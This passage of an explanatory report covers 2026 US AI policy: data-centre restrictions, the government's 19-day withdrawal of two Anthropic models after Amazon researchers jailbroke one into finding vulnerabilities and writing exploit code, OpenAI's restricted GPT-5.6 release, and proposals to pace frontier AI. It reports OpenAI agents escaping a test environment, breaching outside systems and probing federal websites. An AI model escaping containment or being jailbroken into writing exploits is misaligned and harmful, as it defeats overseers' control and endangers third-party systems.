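State legislators have also moved away from offering incentives for data centres. Bernard found that about 32% of the data centre bills he reviewed in 2025 offered or increased incentives, compared with 11% of those in the 2026 sessions. By the end of July, states had enacted 47 of the 2026 bills, including 16 that imposed new regulations and nine that cut existing incentives. Some bills limit the non-disclosure agreements that developers sign with officials, which had helped companies move quickly by keeping their plans secret.

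A Gallup poll published in May found that nearly three-quarters of Americans opposed data centre construction in their area, including more than 60% of Republicans. The companies' haste is one cause, because it made problems harder to avoid. xAI, for example, would have needed fewer portable turbines if it had waited for grid power. Electricity prices have also risen in some areas, and Bernard notes that some activists oppose data centres because they oppose AI.

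Building quickly has still worked for many individual developers. Those who finished their sites before a pause began, or just their applications in New York, have largely escaped it. Their success has made it harder for later developers to do the same.

### The record

| | The federal data centre bill | New York's pause | xAI's turbines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call for the restriction | December 2025, from more than 200 advocacy groups | May 2026 at the latest, when supporters of the legislature's bill rallied in Albany | Air permit rules already existed; the NAACP sued in April 2026 |
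| When it became binding | Not yet; the bill expires on 3 January 2027 | 14 July 2026, by executive order | Before construction, if the October ruling stands |
| What developers built or released in between | About 700 data centres were under construction in May 2026 | Companies had 39 applications pending when the pause began | 69 turbines by July 2026 |
| Whether that changed the outcome | Undecided: the bill would stop unfinished sites but leave completed ones running | Partly: developers with complete applications escaped, but the rush of projects helped to bring about the pause | So far, yes: Colossus 2 got its power early, though xAI may have to pay penalties or install pollution controls |

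## The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models by government order

State and local officials could halt data centres quickly because they already had the power to refuse permits. The US Commerce Department acted even faster in June 2026, when it used existing powers against two finished AI models. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had released them three days earlier. It had no reliable way to tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

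The withdrawal is the clearest counterexample to the premise that restrictions take a long time to become binding. It happened under a president who had promised to leave AI companies alone.

### The order that Trump postponed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Criminals could use the same skill, so the company shared the model only with selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to let them repair their own systems first.

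Officials responded by drafting an executive order that would let developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the idea. Trump invited AI executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May. Lawfare reported that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington.

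*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes a last-minute campaign by David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March. Sacks called Trump that day, as did Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, both of whom were developing advanced models. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing system and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Trump told reporters he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

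The campaign delayed the order by 12 days. On 2 June Trump signed a version that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls nearly identical to the draft, though the maximum period of government access had fallen from 90 days to 30. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking capabilities. Developers may then give the government early access and work with officials to choose the first outside users. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing".

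Officials finished the detailed framework in early August but kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

### How the Commerce Department used export law

Export law mainly controls goods, software and technical information that leave the United States, but it can also cover releasing technology to a foreigner inside the country. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain transactions. The Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Anthropic's letter applied to every foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees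 in the United States.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal powers Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

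Neither power fitted the situation well. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A Biden-era rule had covered only model weights, and Trump's officials had declined to enforce it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that using software over the internet was not an export unless the company transferred the underlying technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power. The risk from Chinese or Russian spies is also a strange reason to exclude a user in Canada.

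One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. But the department lifted the controls after 18 days, so a court had little time to stop them even if they were unlawful. A government can therefore impose a short restriction on doubtful legal grounds and get most of what it wants before a judge rules.

The department could act quickly partly because few people had to agree. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications, but Kessler said an is-informed letter did not need their approval.

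### The reasons for the order

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to researchers at Amazon who found a "jailbreak", a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards because Anthropic built it for the public. The researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

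Anthropic considered this jailbreak minor. In its tests, weaker models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could reproduce the code. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. If it is correct, though, attackers could still get from other models whatever the Amazon technique would have given them with Fable.

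Officials may have worried more about the next jailbreak, since Anthropic says that perfect resistance is probably impossible. The company replied that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A power to block dangerous models can therefore become a general ban on releases if officials need too little evidence to use it.

Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm it, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risks itself. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both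 were extremely strong.

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Kahn had also reported in May that the government paid less attention to who could use GPT-5.5, although tests showed that it was almost as capable as Mythos. The suspicion became less plausible two weeks after the order, when the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its next model too.

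### What customers lost

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, but this did not prevent the model's withdrawal. Few customers could have come to depend on it, though, because it had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. The case therefore doesn't show whether officials would be willing to withdraw a model that hospitals or banks had relied on for years.

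On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos to its other partners, including those abroad.

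When users regained access to Fable, it had a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to screen requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often than before during ordinary programming, and passed them to the older Opus 4.8.

Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a long dispute with the administration risky. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most advanced models, as well as staff and computing power for testing. None of these promises limited what it could train. The order did bar its foreign employees from using the two models, which may have slowed some research, but the main harm to Anthropic was that its best products were off the market for 19 days.

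### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model before launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. OpenAI sent names to the government, which replied with feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

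OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said the company had agreed because this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", since it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. The administration approved a full launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

No law or formal order required OpenAI to wait those 13 days, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two products overnight. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate. A developer may therefore face a restriction in practice long before one becomes legally binding.

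The officials were mainly worried about what outsiders might do with GPT-5.6. They approved its release while OpenAI's own agents, some running on the same model, were involved in the July escape from a test environment.

### Licensing without a statute

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that AI developers now need official permission in practice to release their models, although Congress never passed a law requiring it. The progressive think tank worries about favouritism, for example that officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats.

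The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, but with public disclosure and the right to challenge them in court.

Groups other than Trump's usual opponents also criticized the order. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the order a failure to respect the rule of law. The news site Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, called it the worst version of licensing, partly because the government acted after customers had started using the product.

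Another article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any attempt to require permits without a statute. That may be true of a formal scheme, but a request that the company has accepted is much harder to challenge.

Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Officials need some discretion when a model's abilities surprise them, and legislators in 2025 would have struggled to write a precise rule for Mythos. But a statute could give officials an emergency power and still require them to explain their decisions and hear appeals. Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe releases.

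### The executives who had opposed regulation

Many technology executives had supported Trump because they expected him to leave AI alone. On his first day back in office, he cancelled a Biden-era requirement that companies give the government their safety test results. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late June 2026, executives at frontier AI companies were telling Politico that Trump's improvised controls did more damage than anything Biden had proposed.

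Paul Lekas, of a trade group that represents some leading AI companies, called for a formal process to replace one-off decisions. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that companies were afraid to press the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them too. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, said the government had created "an almost complete moratorium on new releases".

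The near-halt was short, since Fable and GPT-5.6 were widely available by 9 July. The executives' complaint about uncertainty is stronger, because a company can plan for a 30-day review but not for a letter that arrives on a Friday evening and takes effect immediately. Companies that defeat a new law leave the government's older powers in place, and officials who lack a suitable law may use those powers for purposes they don't fit.

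### Sacks's reply and Kimi K3

Sacks thought the real danger was that America would hold back its own companies. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end web coding. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that Kimi K3 also outranked Opus 4.8 in a broader text comparison, at roughly 40% lower cost. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights on 27 July.

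Sacks argued that Kimi K3 was at or near the frontier while America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and plans for officials to approve models before release. He said other countries would not follow American rules, so the rules would mainly slow American companies. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. He said permissionless innovation had won the internet for America and could win AI too, as long as the government dealt with specific risks "in a targeted way". He blamed the demand for controls on "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture".

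Sacks is right that an American approval process cannot stop a Chinese release. The secret framework relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, and it expressly does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Anthropic's tests also support his case, because if Kimi K2.7 could already do what worried officials about Fable, the order mainly inconvenienced Anthropic's customers.

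But the June restrictions cannot explain why Kimi K3 was so good, because Moonshot released it only about a month after the order to Anthropic, and developing such a model takes longer. At most, the restrictions gave American customers a reason to try a Chinese model, though some companies may have preferred Kimi for its price. Gioino (2026) reported that Senate Democrats made a similar complaint in August and blamed the administration's "unfocused, ad hoc approach". Unlike Sacks, who wanted fewer rules, they wanted clearer ones.

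### How far open-weight models are behind

Front-end coding is a narrow test, and open-weight models still trail closed ones on broader measures. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, the skill that had prompted the June order.

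The table compares these leads with the delays that American developers have faced or might have faced.

| Delay before public access | Length | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6.5-month lead in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6's limited release | 13 days | 14% | 7% |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | 19 days | 21% | 10% |
| Longest review under the June order | 30 days | 33% | 15% |
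| Longest review in the May draft | 90 days | 99% | 45% |

A 90-day wait could therefore have used up almost the whole lead in publicly available models, which makes Sacks's opposition to the May draft easier to understand. A 30-day wait would use up much less of it. Neither wait has to slow research, because a company can train its next model while officials examine the current one. Developers also spend some of that time on their own safety tests.

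The gap in cybersecurity also limits what a restriction can achieve. If people can download a model with similar hacking skills six or seven months later, keeping the American model private gives defenders about that long to repair their software. This is a good reason to restrict the model temporarily, but a poor reason to restrict it permanently unless governments can also limit foreign open-weight models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after a developer has published the weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

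### The Public Citizen lawsuit

Campaigners have also turned to the courts, which requires no new law either. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models, according to Claims Journal. Such a ruling would be much stricter than the June order, which left Anthropic free to train new models.

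The suit relies mainly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets a judge order a company to stop them. The nonprofits cite AI leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Those warnings may make it harder for the companies to dismiss the danger as fanciful, but to win, the nonprofits would still have to convince a judge that developing a dangerous technology is an unfair business practice.

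Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must also show that they have lost money or property because of the practice. A customer whom a company has cheated can show this much more easily than someone who fears a future catastrophe. A judge may also hesitate to halt a whole industry while Congress is debating how to regulate it. The companies' popularity would help them less in court than in Congress, as Napster and Aereo discovered, but they could delay a final decision for years by appealing.

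### The record

| | Anthropic's two models | GPT-5.6 | The Public Citizen lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call for the restriction | By 12 June 2026, after Amazon's researchers reported a jailbreak; Altman had asked for licensing in general in May 2023 | By 25 June 2026, when the White House asked for a limited release | 12 November 2026, when the nonprofits sued |
| When it became binding | 12 June 2026, immediately; lifted on 30 June | Never: OpenAI agreed to the request | Not yet |
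| What developers built or released in between | Nothing that affected the decision; Anthropic had released both models on 9 June | A preview for about 20 companies | Development of frontier models has continued |
| Whether that changed the outcome | No: Fable's wide release did not protect it, and both models returned only after negotiations and new safeguards | No: the full launch waited for government approval | Undecided |

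## The AI companies' own requests for a slowdown in 2026

In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. That month, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for a law that would let the government block unsafe models. By the end of the year, he and several competitors had gone further and asked for limits on how fast they could build AI, even though their companies were the best placed to outpace a restriction.

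### Amodei's aviation model

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* starts from the pacing problem. He compares legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the years that Congress can take to pass a law. Thierer sees the slowness of law as a reason to rely on flexible standards, but Amodei concludes that governments have to start on binding rules earlier.

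Anthropic had previously asked for much less. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. The company therefore supported transparency laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois, which would supply evidence for stricter laws later. He thought transparency laws were no longer enough, given Mythos's hacking skills.

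He now wanted the government to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A government agency or an authorised private evaluator would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, but only on those grounds and with protections against political favouritism.

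For products that other industries make with AI's help, Amodei was more worried about too much regulation than too little. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants agencies to prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some tests. He shares part of Andreessen's concern about delayed cures, but not Andreessen's conclusion that AI companies should build as fast as they can.

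On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios. By then, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's view that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to take part.

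### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and breached other companies' systems. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" in automated AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of slowing down later.

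The open letter's careful wording attracted people who disagreed about what should happen next. Mowshowitz collects their comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

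Many signatories were senior, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language. Support was weaker among ordinary staff. By one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The total number of signatories had passed 1,300 by 4 August, according to *STATEMENT* (Gottheimer, 2026), a New Jersey congressman's endorsement.

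The signatories turned to the government because of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by refusing to cooperate even though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Two laboratories may both be safer if both slow down, but if only one does, it may lose customers, investors and researchers to the other. An outside authority could check that both were complying, which neither laboratory can easily do itself.

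### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI did slow down alone twice. On 18 August it announced that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks after the July incident. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. The company was introducing stricter test environments and closer monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. Another reason for caution was its unreleased Astra model, which posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under OpenAI's safety framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that OpenAI moved resources towards safety.

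By 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, because Astra's users were straining its computing capacity. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had recently told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories.

OpenAI announced a second pause in late September. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal government websites. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

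Meanwhile, on 29 September, OpenAI unveiled products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. During Altman's presentation, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The two pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop some of its most valuable work without a law requiring it to. But OpenAI chose when each pause began and what would end it, and neither pause kept Astra from the public for long.

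### The legislators' appeal and Amodei's September essay

On 3 September the lead sponsors of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois asked the companies to act together. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the laboratories would negotiate jointly and outsiders could verify. The legislators did not want the framework to replace legislation, but they turned to the companies because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. People who argue that innovation should outpace calls for restrictions rely on the same prediction.

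Amodei answered nine days later with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was the July incident, which he thought every frontier company should treat as its own because similar but less severe ones had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He feared that within six to 12 months a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet.

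He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks sometimes have government supervisors on site in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
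3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while recognising how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei said companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He stressed that this pacing did not mean halting training.

Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong. He believes that if a slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical abilities, they could greatly reduce the danger. His reasoning is close to Belrose's objection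 to the 2023 pause, but he uses it to support a slowdown now.

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it. Amodei called it only "a start".

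### The proposed speed limit

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five elements of the legislation he wanted Congress to pass: risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. In June he had wanted the government to have power over releases. He now wanted that power to cover training and internal use as well, where the July incident had taken place.

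The speed limit concerns AI research done by AI systems. Companies have long used AI for routine parts of this work, such as writing code to filter training data. At the other extreme, each model might design the next without any human understanding the process. Amodei considers it dangerous for any company to go that far. His proposed law would make a company wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

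Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself "as an experiment". It is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh.

These waits delay AI progress by less than their full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose, hypothetically, that each new model lets them work 1.5 times as fast. During a 14-day wait, they do as much work with the old model as they would have done in a little over nine days with the new one, so they lose less than five days. Over six generations of models, they lose 28 days. With a 60-day wait, they lose 20 days per generation, or 120 in total.

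More detailed forecasts give results of a similar size. The table combines estimates from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Both use models from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, so their estimates are not independent.

| Wait before each new model joins AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
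|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Research continues during the six weeks.

Gould and Bostock point out that none of this adds up to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. In their model, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days. If that ratio held for longer waits, companies would have to wait nearly six months before using each new model in their research to delay superintelligence by one year.

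### Whether the companies can slow down alone

David Sacks told the companies on 13 September to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". House Speaker Mike Johnson also said they could slow down without Congress. He rejected an emergency moratorium and proposed a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main laboratories, according to Basu.

The companies' actions since then partly support Sacks and Johnson. OpenAI paused training a second time, and Anthropic let in outside evaluators and put off a large training run. Anthropic's restraint did not hurt its share price, which rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's November essay, although investors may have expected a 14-day wait to cost very little.

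Anthropic wants the law to impose a wait at least four times as long as the one it chose for itself. A company might do this because it sincerely wanted to slow down but feared its competitors, or because it wanted a reputation for caution without giving up much. Anthropic's actions so far don't show whether it is sincere.

Sacks is also wrong about permission if the companies want to slow down together. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, which exists to stop companies from dividing up markets or restricting supply. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. The government could probably remove that legal obstacle without imposing a slowdown.

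### The regulatory-capture objection

Sacks accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to achieve regulatory capture. "Dario believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute," he wrote; "we believe it is too powerful to centralize." He also says a "DMV for AI", named after the unpopular state offices that issue American driving licences, would leave models awaiting approval while China went ahead.

Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most advanced models. The state laws it backed do place their heaviest duties on large developers. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite extensive food and labour regulation, though large chains probably find it easier to comply.

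The exemptions protect small companies only while they stay small. A start-up that reached the frontier would face the same tests, evaluators and waiting periods as Anthropic, with less money to pay for them. A speed limit could also help preserve the leaders' positions. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Open-weight developers might have particular trouble with a law that let the government reverse a release. Amodei says he wants to leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their risks.

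O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, defends the sincerity of the other signatories he knows. He may well be right, but sincere people can still support rules that benefit their employers. Looking at what a particular law would require is more useful. Independent evaluators, published reasons for decisions and a right of appeal would make regulatory capture harder. Amodei asks for at least the first, and for a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions.

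### Financial motives

Some critics on the left share Sacks's suspicion. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI want a slowdown because they are spending money so quickly. If the leading companies all trained fewer large models, they could save money without losing ground to one another. Wimbish and Dayen describe the companies' reported plan for a joint standards organisation as "cartelization", and would rather the government used existing laws.

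This explanation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI was short of computing power in September, so pausing training could have freed chips for paying customers. Anthropic had less need of a slowdown to rescue its finances. By August it was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, more than seven times its rate at the end of 2025, and it reportedly had positive adjusted operating income in its latest quarter.

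The timing of Anthropic's warnings also made people suspicious. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that the company called for a way to pause only days after it confidentially filed to go public. Sceptics saw the warning as business strategy, since it drew attention to the growing power of the company's models. That autumn, Altman postponed OpenAI's own share offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions". This is harder to explain as promotion, though OpenAI was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

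Sacks suggested another motive, that the companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. That fear is probably real, but a company driven mainly by it would want a law that protected it from being sued. Amodei instead argues, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that AI laws should not weaken existing liability and that a company that obeys them should still be responsible for harm it carelessly causes.

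### Trump's reply that whoever wins AI wins

Trump answered the September appeals with "Whoever wins AI, wins." He called the executives' fears "a hoax" and said the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". He also asked when business leaders had ever requested regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

That question is hard to reconcile with Sacks's theory, because a company cannot expect regulation both to let it dominate its market and to bankrupt it. The measures the companies have taken so far have neither made them dominant nor bankrupted them. Trump has not treated the risks entirely as a hoax. His administration withdrew Anthropic's models in June, and in September he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers.

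His concern about China is a stronger argument against a longer slowdown. By the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work, a law that made only American companies wait 60 to 90 days could use up 3.5 to 5 months of the country's estimated lead of four to eight months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would use up about one month. Amodei wants to protect the lead with stricter export controls on chips, and he says it is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If he is wrong about the export controls, the United States could lose most of its lead under his proposal.

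### Critics who want the companies to stop

People who favour a halt consider the companies' proposals far too weak. Nate Soares of MIRI said the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were "softpedaling" a danger to everyone's life. He argued that officials would close a bridge at once if experts disagreed as seriously about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz replied that the soft wording had allowed so many important people to sign.

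Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's September plan as an offer to slow to 50 km/h, but decided after the November essay that 85 was closer. He calculates that Anthropic's 14-day waits would give humanity 84 more days, assuming six more generations of models and no progress during the waits. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

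Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes careful developers can make the risks very small. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it decided safe development was impossible. Lifland doubts that a year or two of extra research would be enough and expects the work to take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China the United States was serious about an agreement.

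The central disagreement is therefore about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligent AI, and nobody has reliable evidence on that. But critics can call Anthropic's current policy inadequate without relying on Lifland's longer estimate, because the policy gains only 37 days and Amodei's own standard is an extra year or two. Amodei's proposed law might come closer, because the agency could extend the waiting period, but Congress would have to pass it first.

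Sanders and Casar want Congress to pass a ban instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026) quotes Casar's response the day after Amodei's essay: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

### The record

| | The companies' requests for a slowdown |
|---|---|
| First call for the restriction | 4 June 2026, when Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause |
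| When it became binding | Not yet; the September accord and Anthropic's 14-day wait are voluntary |
| What developers built or released in between | GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, among other models |
| Whether that changed the outcome | Undecided: faster progress and the July incident led the companies to ask for more, but Congress has not acted |

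## Proposals to ban superintelligence

The waiting periods that AI companies have proposed would delay superintelligence by a few months. Others want to ban it, and since October 2025 they have produced a public statement, a draft treaty and a bill in Congress, none of which is in force. A ban would be of little use after someone had built a superintelligence, whereas New York capped Uber's fleet three years late and still got much of what it wanted.

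### The 2025 statement and its two conditions

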